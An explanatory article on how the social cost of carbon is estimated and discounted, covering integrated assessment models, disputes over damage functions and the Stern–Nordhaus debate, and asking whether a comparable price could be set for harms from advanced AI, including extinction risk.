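# The social cost of carbon as a precedent for pricing AI harms to future generations

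## What is the social cost of carbon, and why would anyone want one for AI?

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the present monetary value of all future damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. Government analysts use it to judge whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. Much of the damage will fall on people not yet born, and the SCC is governments' most developed attempt to price harm to them. That makes it an obvious model for anyone who wants to price the harm that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do to later generations.

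Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that would cost industry $1 billion and keep 10 million tons of carbon dioxide out of the air, at $100 per ton. If a ton does $50 of damage, the rule prevents only $500 million in losses, and the regulator should drop it. If a ton does $230 of damage, the rule prevents $2.3 billion in losses. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) puts the damage at $230 for a ton emitted in 2030 and $190 for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. The US government has since abandoned the estimate, but regulators still have to decide whether such rules are worth their cost.

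Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's total costs with its total benefits, both measured in money. Any harm left out of the totals is in effect counted as zero. In 2008 a US appeals court sent a fuel economy rule back to the Department of Transportation, which had put no value on the emissions the rule would cut. The judges accepted that estimates varied, but held that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero." After that ruling, EPA analysts began to include carbon figures regularly in their assessments of new rules.

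### The economics behind the figure

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and are not compensated. The British economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920, used the example of factory smoke, which leaves soot that the neighbors have to wash off. Because the owner doesn't pay for the washing, the factory makes more smoke than it would if the owner bore all the costs.

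The relevant figure for a decision is usually the marginal damage, which is the extra damage from one more small unit of an activity when everything else stays the same. One more car on a crowded road might delay each of 600 drivers by two seconds. Nobody would notice, but the delays would add up to 20 minutes. The SCC is the marginal damage from emitting one more ton, so multiplying it by all the tons ever emitted would not give the total cost of climate change.

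Pigou's remedy was a corrective tax equal to the marginal damage, now often called a Pigouvian tax. With a tax of $230 a ton, a cement plant that can avoid emitting a ton for $150 will do so, and a plant that would have to spend $400 will pay the tax and emit. The regulator doesn't need to know what each plant would spend to cut emissions, but it does need the right tax rate, which the SCC is meant to supply for carbon.

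Because the damage from a ton arrives over centuries, analysts also convert it to present value, what a future sum is worth today. They divide a loss that comes *t* years from now by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which they reduce future losses. At 2 percent a year, $1,000 of flood damage a century from now counts as $138. At 5 percent, it counts as less than $8. Small changes in the rate therefore change the SCC a lot. For a ton emitted in 2030, EPA gives $140 at a starting rate of 2.5 percent and $380 at 1.5 percent. The $1 billion rule passes at either rate, but a $3 billion rule with the same effect would pass only at the lower one.

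The figure comes from models that link the economy, emissions, climate and damage. It is meant to cover everything from crop yields and illness to flooding and the risk of conflict, but modelers cannot measure much of this. EPA acknowledges that whatever they omit gets an implicit value of zero, so the published numbers are probably too low.

### Harm to people who cannot object

People who live near a factory can sue the owner over its smoke, vote for a council that will fine him, or agree to put up with the smoke in return for money. Most of the people whom carbon dioxide will harm can do none of these things. The driver or the power company benefits today, while the damage continues for so long that EPA's projections run to 2300.

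EPA defines the benefit of cutting emissions as the amount the affected people would be willing to pay to avoid the damage. Nobody can ask these people, so analysts have to answer for them. Many disputes over the SCC are about how to do that, for example how rich to assume these people will be and how much a death among them should count.

### The proposal for AI

Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, applied the same reasoning to the end of humanity in a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He calls extinction "the ultimate market failure", because the people with the most at stake are mostly not yet born. They cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, and they have no market in which to show what survival is worth to them.

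Leigh puts the difference between extinction and other disasters into a standard formula for social welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−δt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time t, and δ discounts later wellbeing. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. E averages over possible futures, and the integral adds up the years. A depression or a war lowers c temporarily, but extinction sets S to 0 permanently, which makes every later term zero.

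Leigh also explains why private companies would do too little about this. The extinction probability (p) rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defenses, such as safety research and monitoring. A company that builds a more capable model earns the profit, whereas much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to rivals and later generations. Governments also have a reason to underinvest in safety, since every country gains when one of them pays for it. The textbook response would be a corrective price on dangerous capability, but Leigh does not name one and says the aim is not to advocate a single policy. Leigh asks officials assessing a new technology to also consider how it would change the yearly chance of extinction.

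One weakness in the comparison with carbon is that warming would harm people who are alive in 2200, whereas human extinction would leave nobody alive then. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, so people who never come to exist have lost nothing. The absence of all those worthwhile lives is an enormous loss on the total view, on which an outcome's value is the sum of wellbeing. Leigh accepts that the externality on future generations exists only for someone who gives their possible lives some weight. He finds it hard to believe that extra worthwhile lives have no value, which is an appeal to intuition more than an argument. He also points to calculations that support heavy spending on safety for the sake of people now alive, whichever view is right.

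The other weak point is that AI developers would share the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of the race to build artificial general intelligence, contrasts this with the usual externality, in which a third party bears all the harm. In the study's model, a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop the race, even though the developers are also at risk. Most of the harm is also still external, because a developer who dies along with everyone else bears only about one eight-billionth of the loss to people now alive and none of the loss to later generations.

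*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a July 2026 survey of possible AI taxes by two Carnegie Mellon University researchers, examines two externalities at length, both far smaller than the harm Leigh starts with: higher water and electricity prices near data centers, and the displacement of workers. In Ohio's data center corridor, for instance, a utility told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. Utilities already meter electricity and water, so a corrective tax could be based on measured use. The right rate is still uncertain, and a uniform rate would be wrong in many places because a gallon of water drawn in a dry region does more harm than one drawn in a wet region.

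Faivre and Cen discuss catastrophic risk at the end of their section on externalities, under "other potential externalities", after misinformation, discrimination, privacy and cyberattacks. They count it as an externality because companies take the gains from frontier models while the risk falls on society and future generations. They add that the risk burdens people even if no catastrophe occurs, because they fear it and take precautions. They call the capability of future systems, the probability of disaster and the expected harm "inherently speculative."

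For the risks of large models, they therefore suggest a tax on unusually high profits, which they concede does not price any particular harm at the margin. The tax would collect money from the companies that gain most, and that money could pay for oversight. But a company with the same profits would owe the same amount whether its next model was safe or reckless. Their survey matches taxes to harms but gives no corrective rate for the gravest harm.

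(Data centers also cause carbon emissions. The ordinary SCC already applies to those, and Faivre and Cen warn against taxing them twice. An SCC for AI would have to cover the other harms.)

### Does any government have a figure?

No government appears to have published an official damage figure for AI risk. The UK government ranks national dangers, most recently in its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials score sudden events, such as floods and terrorist attacks, from 1 to 5 for impact. They class AI, like climate change, as a "chronic" risk, one that wears away the economy, security or way of life over many years, and assess it by a separate method. The AI entry in the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025) describes biased decisions, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs, but doesn't estimate the damage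 in money. The science and technology department also keeps a register for AI alone, which includes scenarios of losing control of an AI system, as the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in an answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*.

In 2022, the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) produced the assessment, which covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. Requiring an assessment still falls short of setting a common price that every agency can use in its calculations.

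Officials do have estimates of what regulating AI would cost. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), written for the EU's AI Act, estimates the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, but gives no amount for benefits such as lower risks to citizens' safety and fundamental rights. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance*, a study for the British government, likewise analyses business costs quantitatively and consumer harm qualitatively. The practical reason for wanting an SCC for AI is that a regulator considering a rule that would cost AI developers $1 billion has no figure for the harm it would prevent, much like the fuel economy officials before the 2008 ruling.

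Some numbers exist outside government, but none can serve as a damage figure. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to have at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. Catastrophic harm is defined by a threshold, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the category includes both a $101 billion loss and human extinction. Academic economists have estimated the cost of extinction risk itself. One of them, Charles Jones, told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1 percent risk would justify economically large action.

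### Two kinds of harm, and a test

A category that includes both a $101 billion loss and extinction is too broad to price. Gradual harms leave people alive but affect them unequally. Some workers lose wages while shareholders gain, or one town pays more for power so that customers elsewhere can use a chatbot. These losses come in small amounts, and money can make up for at least part of them. Extinction is a single total loss that leaves nobody to compensate. Only its probability can change by small amounts, so a price would have to apply to a change in that probability, such as a one-in-a-million increase. A disaster that killed millions but left survivors able to rebuild would not count as extinction.

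To work for either kind, the carbon method needs inputs that may not be available for AI. House insurers have good data. Leigh notes that the yearly chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, which insurers know from long records. The data for carbon are patchier, but they exist, and each step of the method raises a question for AI.

| Step | What carbon supplies | What AI would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
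| Count the activity | A ton, which adds the same warming wherever it is emitted | A unit, perhaps of computing power, that tracks the harm |
| Link it to a hazard | An estimate of the warming per ton | An estimate of the lost work, or the change in p, per unit |
| Turn the hazard into losses | Records of how heat and floods affect people | Records of comparable losses |
| Value the losses | Future people with incomes and risks to their lives | The same, or a value for there being no people |
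| Convert to the present | A disputed discount rate | A rate that also makes sense for survival |
| Price one more unit | A change too small to alter the wider economy | A change that is equally small |

Payroll records might fill several of these gaps for lost wages but none for extinction, so each method has to pass the test separately for each of the two kinds of harm.

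## How does a model turn one ton of carbon into a dollar figure?

Because nobody can observe the damage from a single ton of carbon dioxide, economists calculate it with an integrated assessment model, which links the economy and the climate. They run the model over a century or more, then run it again with slightly more carbon dioxide in the air. Any difference in damage between the two runs comes from the extra gas.

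### Running the model twice

EPA divides the work into four parts, which it calls modules. In the first, modelers project population, income and emissions. A larger, richer population emits more, and richer people will also pay more to avoid a given harm. Past trends are of little use for predicting the world in 2300, where the projections end. EPA's population figures come from researchers who extended a United Nations statistical method and asked ten leading demographers to review the results. The demographers thought the range for world fertility in 2300, from 1.66 to 2.23 children per woman, was too narrow. After further questioning, they recommended a lower bound of 1.20, and the researchers widened the range.

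A climate model then converts the emissions into concentrations of greenhouse gases, and those into temperatures. A damage function converts the warming into losses. These include lost crops, flooded property, and deaths, and the modelers have to assign a money value to the deaths. In the last module they discount the losses to present value.

This first run is the baseline. The modelers then add a pulse of emissions in a single year, change nothing else, and run the model again. The extra gas makes later years slightly warmer and therefore more damaging. They discount the extra damage in each year, add up the results, and divide by the number of tons in the pulse:

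SCC = (1/m) · Σ (D′_t − D_t) / (1 + r)^t

Here m is the size of the pulse in tons, D_t is the damage in year t without the pulse, and D′_t is the damage with it. As before, r is the discount rate, and Σ means the sum over all years.

Suppose the pulse is 1 million tons, the discount rate is 2 percent, and damage occurs on only three dates. The figures are invented.

| Years from now | Damage without pulse | Damage with pulse | Extra damage | Discount factor | Present value |
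|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1,000.00 billion | $1,000.03 billion | $30 million | 0.673 | $20.2 million |
| 80 | $5,000.00 billion | $5,000.10 billion | $100 million | 0.205 | $20.5 million |
| 200 | $20,000.00 billion | $20,000.20 billion | $200 million | 0.019 | $3.8 million |

The present values add up to $44.5 million, so the SCC is $44.50 per ton. The extra damage is largest 200 years from now, but after discounting, the damage from that time makes up less than a tenth of the total.

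The SCC depends only on the difference between the two runs, so it doesn't change if a modeler overstates damage by the same amount in both. But a mistake about how fast damage rises with temperature directly affects the SCC, which is why economists argue so much about the shape of the damage function.

### The damage function in DICE

The Yale economist William Nordhaus first presented the best-known model, DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy), in 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version, DICE-2023. It treats the world as one economy that makes a single product, and calculates output in each period as:

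Q = (1 − Λ) · (1 − Ω) · A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labor, and A is productivity. Together they give what the world could produce in an unchanged climate. Λ is the share of output that goes to cutting emissions, and Ω is the share lost to climate damage. In a 2023 working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus give the damage function as:

Ω = 0.003467 · T²

T is the rise in average global temperature since 1765, in degrees Celsius. At 3°C, the formula gives a loss of 3.1 percent of output. About half of this, 1.6 percentage points, comes from published studies of climate damage. Another point comes from a study of tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes greatly and often irreversibly. The last half point, about a sixth of the total, is the economists' own judgment-based allowance for harms that the studies leave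 out.

Because the temperature is squared, twice the warming does four times the damage, and a ton does more harm in a hotter world. In a $100 trillion economy that is already 1.5°C warmer, another thousandth of a degree costs about $1 billion a year. At 3°C, it costs about $2 billion. The SCC therefore depends on what everyone else emits. For a ton emitted in 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus get $66 if current policies continue, but $50 if all governments adopt the policy that does best in the model's own cost-benefit terms, which keeps the world cooler. (Both figures are in 2019 dollars.)

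By design, the formula also ignores the speed of warming and uses only the current temperature. A 3°C rise therefore removes the same share of output in the final year whether it took 50 years or 200, although the faster rise would give people much less time to adapt. Because Ω is a share of output, a richer world loses more dollars at the same temperature.

Two other models date from the early 1990s. Chris Hope built PAGE for European policymakers, and Richard Tol built FUND, at first to study transfers of money between countries. DICE has one damage equation for the whole world, whereas PAGE calculates losses by region, and FUND by region and by sector, such as farming and forestry. The breakdown by sector makes it easier to see where FUND's total comes from, but each sector needs its own equation, and Tol described at least one of them as ad hoc.

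### What EPA did in 2023

EPA had relied on DICE, FUND and PAGE together since 2009. In its 2023 report, it dropped all three and chose the best available method for each module. For damages, it used three methods side by side.

One was the Data-driven Spatial Climate Impact Model (DSCIM), from a research group called the Climate Impact Lab. The researchers divide the world into nearly 25,000 regions and estimate losses in health, energy use, labor and farming, and along coasts. For health, they use local death records from 40 countries with 38 percent of the world's people. They compare death rates in the same place in hotter and cooler years, so that lasting differences between places, such as the quality of hospitals, don't distort the result. They also measure how much less deadly heat is in places that are richer or more used to it, and use this to predict how people elsewhere will adapt.

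The Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE), developed under an initiative of the research institute Resources for the Future, covers 184 countries and the same kinds of harm except labor. Its health estimates combine the results of published studies. The 2022 paper that presented the model, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, reports an average estimate of $185 per ton at a 2 percent starting discount rate, but 90 percent of the model's results fall between $44 and $413.

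EPA's remaining damage function comes from a meta-analysis by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, which statistically combined the results of 20 studies published through 2015. It relates total losses directly to temperature, so it can't separate the losses due to deaths from those due to failed crops.

EPA combined each of three damage functions with three starting discount rates and ran each of the nine combinations 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. This produced nine distributions of the damage per ton. EPA then averaged the results for the three damage functions at each rate. For a ton emitted in 2020, the published figures are $120 at 2.5 percent, $190 at 2 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent, in 2020 dollars.

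In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper calls this the state of the art in carrying out the four steps. The results from the different damage functions also seem to support one another. At a 2 percent discount rate, DSCIM and GIVE both give $190 a ton for 2020, and the meta-analysis gives $200.

The agreement between the two totals is less reassuring because their components differ widely. For a ton emitted in 2030, DSCIM estimates $233 in damage and GIVE estimates $219. Health accounts for $179 of the DSCIM total and farming for only $4, while in GIVE health accounts for $104 and farming for $103. DSCIM also includes $47 for lost labor, which GIVE omits. The farming estimates differ by a factor of about 25, so the totals match partly by luck.

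All three methods also share many gaps, which EPA says include most effects of changing rainfall, most damage from extreme weather, and ocean acidification. DSCIM and GIVE leave out infectious disease, conflict, migration and species loss. Neither accounts for how one kind of harm can worsen another, as when farms and power stations compete for the same scarce water. EPA's figures also exclude any lasting effect of warming on economic growth. For coasts, the researchers assume that people know exactly how far the sea will rise and always choose the cheapest protection. EPA did count the main benefits of carbon dioxide and warming, which are faster crop growth and fewer deaths from cold.

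Nobody knows how much these gaps matter. EPA cites a study in which eight tipping points together raise the SCC by about 25 percent on average. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, describes an earlier model, built with two colleagues, in which five tipping points can trigger one another. Together, the five raise the initial SCC nearly eightfold.

### Are the damage functions made up?

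The MIT economist Robert Pindyck thought the models had a much more basic problem than missing categories. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he asked what integrated assessment models tell us and answered, "Very little." He called the damage functions in most of them "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation."

Economic theory gives no guide to the shape of the curve relating warming to economic losses. Nordhaus squared the temperature increase, but other formulas are just as consistent with theory. Modelers then choose numbers that produce the losses most experts expect at 2°C to 4°C. Nordhaus had supported his choice with a statement by the UN's climate panel that 4°C of warming could cost 1 to 5 percent of world output. The panel had taken those numbers from a survey of integrated assessment models, so the models were partly being checked against their own results.

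Pindyck also doubted DICE's assumption that warming lowers only the level of output. Warming could also slow growth if it destroys ecosystems for good or diverts money from research and investment to sea walls. A 3 percent loss in the level of output stays at 3 percent, but cutting yearly growth from 2 percent to 1.9 percent leaves the economy about 9 percent smaller after 100 years, and the gap keeps widening.

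Pindyck was less worried about warming of 2°C or 3°C, where most economists agreed that losses would be small, though he thought they might all be wrong. At 5°C or more, he considered the formulas meaningless. Statistical studies of past weather cannot be used to estimate losses at that level, because they cover short periods and small changes in temperature, and nobody has observed an economy over several decades at 5°C above its usual temperature.

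The choice of curve matters a lot at such temperatures. The DICE-2023 formula gives a loss of 12.5 percent of output at 6°C. According to Cai, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed adding a steeper term to an earlier DICE formula so that half of output would be lost at 6°C. The extra term makes little difference at low temperatures, so researchers can't tell from records of mild warming which curve is more accurate. The steeper curve, however, gives a much higher SCC.

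Barrage and Nordhaus concede part of this. They put what they call a "warning label" on their damage equation, which they fitted to estimates for 1°C to 4°C, but point out that temperatures in their scenarios stay within that range for the first hundred years. They also argue that no model can copy the real world exactly, and that a simple model can show the trade-off between consumption now and later more clearly than a detailed one. They add that different models give similar answers when they use the same discount rate. At a constant 2 percent, DICE-2023 gives an SCC of $176 for 2020, close to EPA's $190.

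EPA responds differently, saying that DSCIM replaces assumed curves with ones estimated from records of deaths, harvests and working hours. This is a good reply for moderate warming, and it answers much of the criticism that the curves are "made up." It works less well for high warming, because DSCIM also has to extend its curves beyond any climate in which its data were collected. EPA's projections run for almost three centuries, a significant share of the simulated temperatures exceed 4°C, and a significant part of the discounted damage comes after 2100, so the defense that DICE stays in a safe range for a century doesn't help. Agreement between models doesn't settle the matter either, since they could all be wrong about temperatures at which none of them can be tested.

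Anyone who wants to build a damage function for AI would face this problem from the start, because the worst harms have no precedent.

Pindyck compared cutting emissions to buying insurance against a catastrophe. He saw a case for starting with a carbon tax at the US government's figure, which was $33 a ton at the time, and adjusting it later. EPA notes that he has consistently supported updating the government's estimates.

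### How far the estimates still move

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2026) estimates that each 1°C of warming reduces world output by more than 20 percent in the long run. In DICE-2023, warming from 1°C to 2°C reduces output by about 1 percent. Bilal and Känzig put the social cost of carbon at more than $1,200 a ton, over six times EPA's central figure for 2020. At $1,200 a ton, a rule that prevented 10 million tons of emissions would be worth $12 billion.

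Their result differs so much because they measure temperature differently. Earlier researchers mostly looked at whether a country's output falls when that country is unusually warm. Bilal and Känzig use natural swings in global temperature, which correlate with extreme weather much more closely than a single country's temperature does. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research center at a French business school, adds that global temperature may capture losses that spread between countries through supply chains. Comparing countries can miss a shock that hits all of them at once.

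The drawback is that the planet has only one average temperature each year. This gives Bilal and Känzig far less independent variation than a study of many countries would have, and makes it harder to rule out some other cause of a worldwide slowdown in the same years. Their SCC also rose between drafts, from $1,065 in May 2024 to $1,367 by that November, although their estimated loss stayed at 12 percent per degree. The final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal, so other economists have to take it seriously, but the EDHEC Climate Institute places it at the upper end of current estimates.

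Another very high estimate was retracted. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a study in *Nature* that put the cost of climate change at $38 trillion a year by 2049 (Retraction Watch, *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change*, 2025). They used four decades of data from about 1,600 regions and projected that climate change would lower world output in 2100 by 62 percent. Other researchers then found that data from one country, Uzbekistan, for 1995 to 1999 had skewed the result. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell to 23 percent (Woodward and Ballard, *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*, *Wall Street Journal*, 2025).

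The authors issued a revised analysis in August 2025, which still showed substantial damage by mid-century. *Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025, with plans to submit a new version, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change, will resubmit* (2025). By then, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum for central banks and financial supervisors, had already used the original paper to update its estimates of how climate change could affect the economy, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

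## Why did Stern and Nordhaus disagree about discounting, and does it matter for AI?

Two economists can agree about every loss that a ton of carbon dioxide will cause and still disagree about the SCC, because they discount those losses at different rates. The most famous dispute over this began in 2006, when the British economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government. Stern called for large cuts in emissions right away, at a cost of about 1 percent of output a year. William Nordhaus, using his DICE model, had long recommended small cuts at first and larger ones later. Most of the difference came from the discount rate. (Nordhaus died on October 30, 2026, at the age of 85, according to Newsroom America's *Nobel Laureate Economist William Nordhaus Dies at 85* (2026), which cites Yale's own newsletter.)

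### The Ramsey rule

Stern and Nordhaus used the same formula, which comes from a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey. In it, a dollar of future damage counts for less than a dollar of damage today, both because it comes later and because it will probably fall on richer people.

Pure time preference (δ) covers the first reason. It reduces the weight of future wellbeing by a fixed percentage each year, so that after t years the weight is e^(−δt). The second reason depends on growth in consumption per person (g) and on the elasticity of marginal utility (η), which is how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. After t years of growth people are e^(gt) times as rich as today, so an extra dollar is worth e^(−ηgt) times as much to them. Multiplying the two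 weights gives:

e^(−δt) · e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

This is the same as discounting at a single yearly rate:

r = δ + ηg

(The version with e compounds continuously, and gives nearly the same results as dividing by (1 + *r*)^t.)

*Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler 2025) lists the values of δ and η that Stern and Nordhaus each defended. The rest of the table follows from these values if consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year.

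| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 1 | 2 |
| Discount rate, r | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Weight after 100 years because it is later | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Weight after 100 years because people are richer | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years | $202,000 | $11,000 |

Stern's figure is 18 times Nordhaus's. Their disagreement about how to compare the future with the present (δ) accounts for a factor of about 4, and their disagreement about how to compare rich people with poor people (η) accounts for a factor of about 4.5, so the two contribute about equally to the gap.

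A gap this large can reverse a decision. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, reduced the question to whether people should give up 1 percent of output now to prevent a loss of 5 percent of output in a century. The benefit is 4.5 times the cost with Stern's numbers, but about a tenth of the cost with values that he thought most economists would find reasonable (δ and g at 2 percent and η at 2, which make r 6 percent).

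### Why the SCC moves by less

The SCC doesn't change by a factor of 18, because much of the damage from a ton comes sooner than 100 years from now. In Bressler's model, half of the deaths that an extra ton causes occur within a century. With the two rates in the table, Stern's value for a loss is 1.8 times Nordhaus's if the loss comes in 20 years, and 4.3 times if it comes in 50. For a loss 200 years away the ratio is 330, but even Stern would count only 4 percent of such a loss, so it adds little to either total. When Bressler switches from Nordhaus's parameters to Stern's, the SCC rises by a factor of 4. (It is even more sensitive to how modelers value deaths in poor countries.)

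The gap was wider in 2006. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta reported in *Accounting for well-being* (2006) that Nordhaus put the damage at about $13 per ton of carbon and Stern at about $310. (A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide.) Putting Stern's δ into DICE and changing nothing else raised Nordhaus's figure to about $150.

### Ethics or observed behavior?

Stern treated δ as an ethical matter. A child born in 2100 will suffer from hunger as much as a child born today, so her date of birth is no reason to count her suffering less. Stern accepted only one reason for a positive δ, that humanity might die out before she is born, and he set δ at 0.1 percent a year to allow for that.

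Nordhaus based his discount rate on how much people save and the returns they earn, which show how they trade the present against the future. If investments earn 4.5 percent, $11,000 invested today will grow to $1 million in a century. If a government instead spends $100,000 to spare its citizens' descendants a $1 million loss a century from now, it gives up an investment that would have left them about $9 million. This argument works even for someone who cares about future people as much as about present ones. But it requires someone to make the investment and leave it alone for 100 years. If the government spends the $100,000 on a tax cut and people use it for vacations, their descendants suffer the damage and have no fund to make up for it.

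Nordhaus wanted r to match market returns, so he could change δ and η as long as r stayed about the same. Dasgupta notes that in 2006 Nordhaus was using a δ that started at 3 percent, with η at 1. At 1.5 percent growth, that also gives an r of 4.5 percent.

Weitzman agreed with Nordhaus that economists should infer society's preferences from behavior, and he accused Stern of imposing his own. *Discounting Nordhaus*, a critique based on classical growth theory, makes the opposite complaint that inferring δ and η from market returns gives the government the preferences of people who own capital. Stern later replied in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2* (2014) that economists who apply standard discounting often overlook problems with market information and pay too little attention to how large the damage could be. The size matters because severe damage would reduce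 growth and therefore lower r.

There is no single market rate of return. Weitzman gives about 1 percent for short-term US government debt and about 7 percent for stocks. A project whose benefits are largest when the economy is booming should be discounted at the stock rate, and one whose benefits are unrelated to the economy should get the lower rate. Weitzman argued that protecting farmland and coasts could fall in between. Averaging the present values calculated at the two rates gives an effective rate of 1.7 percent over a century. An economist can therefore accept Nordhaus's method and still end up with a rate close to Stern's.

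### Dasgupta's objection

Dasgupta had little problem with Stern's δ, but he thought an η of 1 was far too low. An η of 1 means that a 1 percent change in income has the same value whoever gets it and whenever they get it (Quiggin 2006, *Reviewing the Stern Review again*). A 1 percent gain for a billionaire would count as much as a 1 percent gain for a farm laborer. Under Stern's values, people today should therefore make large sacrifices for descendants who will probably be much richer.

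To show how extreme this is, Dasgupta considered an economy with no uncertainty, in which investment earns 4 percent. If growth comes only from saving, the share of income that people should save is:

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

Stern's values imply an optimal savings rate of (4 − 0.1) / 4, or 97.5 percent. People in the UK were saving about 15 percent at the time, and Dasgupta called the 97.5 percent figure "patently absurd." With η at 3 and the same δ, the optimal rate drops to 32.5 percent.

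The example is a little unfair to Stern, because better technology makes people richer even if they don't save, so they need to save less. But Dasgupta is still right that someone who thinks all generations matter equally can choose a high discount rate by caring more about the poor than the rich. With growth at 2 percent, a δ of zero and an η of 3 give a discount rate of 6 percent, the same as Weitzman's conventional values.

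A higher η can also favor doing more about climate change, because it gives more weight to outcomes in which warming leaves people poor. Dasgupta said that only further calculations could show whether this outweighs the effect that favors doing less, and criticized Stern for not publishing any.

### What if nobody knows the right rate?

Weitzman was skeptical of Stern's numbers, but he thought uncertainty about the discount rate brought the answer closer to Stern's. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 6 percent or 1.4 percent, which was Stern's central figure. An analyst should average the discount factors, which are the present values of a future dollar, rather than the rates. A dollar in 100 years is worth 0.2 cents today at 6 percent and 25 cents at 1.4 percent. The average is about 12 cents, which corresponds to a rate of about 2 percent, well below the 3.7 percent average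 of the two rates. Over longer periods, the higher rate contributes less to the average, and the effective rate falls toward the lowest one that might be right. British official discount rates also decline over time, as Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) shows.

Weitzman also thought that the strongest reason to cut emissions might be insurance against a small chance of ruin, and that both sides were wrong to concentrate on how much a fairly poor generation should give up for a richer one. He suspected that Stern had used a low discount rate to express a fear of catastrophe that the model couldn't handle, and that Stern might turn out to be right for the wrong reasons.

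Economists have since moved toward the middle. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on the discount rate for long-term public projects. The median answer was 2 percent, which is also EPA's central starting rate, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 10 percent, according to a working-paper version, but more than 90 percent of the experts could accept a rate between 1 and 3 percent. Most did not rely on the simple Ramsey rule, so they agree more about the number than about the reasons for it. A later study that included philosophers, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, reached a similar conclusion.

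A rough agreement on a 2 percent discount rate may be good enough for pricing a ton of carbon dioxide. AI makes discounting harder because it could change both the chance that humanity survives and the rate of economic growth, and the discount rate depends on both.

### The chance of extinction is part of the rate

Stern's 0.1 percent is itself an extinction probability (p), measured per year. It is clearer to give it a separate place in the formula:

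r = δ + p + ηg

Stern's δ is then zero and his p is 0.1 percent a year, which implies an almost 10 percent chance of extinction within a century.

Suppose AI raised p to 1 percent a year. With Stern's η and 1.5 percent growth, r would rise from 1.6 to 2.5 percent, and the present value of $1 million of flood damage in 100 years would fall from $202,000 to $82,000. It would fall because there would be a 63 percent chance that nobody was left to suffer the flood. So a government that took AI risk seriously would have to lower its SCC. The size of the cut would depend on how long the danger lasted. If p stayed at 1 percent for only ten years and then returned to 0.1 percent, the present value of the flood damage would be about $185,000.

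An analyst who estimates the SCC can choose p in advance, because one more ton of carbon dioxide hardly affects it. An analyst who evaluates an AI safety rule can't do this, because the rule is meant to change p. If p stayed at 0.1 percent forever, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. A rule that cut p to 0.09 percent would add 111 years. An analyst who used the same fixed discount rate with and without the rule would miss this benefit.

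The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that the same term discourages people from preventing extinction. They compare the risk that one person dies with the risk that everyone does. A completely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between the two, since either would kill her. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as about herself can worry less about her own death, because her children would survive to enjoy what she saved, but extinction would kill them too. In a population of constant size, births offset individual deaths, so p is the only reason left in the model to discount the future.

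This leads to the paradox that as people come to believe extinction is more likely, they become less patient and less willing to pay now for later benefits, including preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, when people believe that a particular measure will reduce the risk. They can then support it and lower their estimate of p at the same time.

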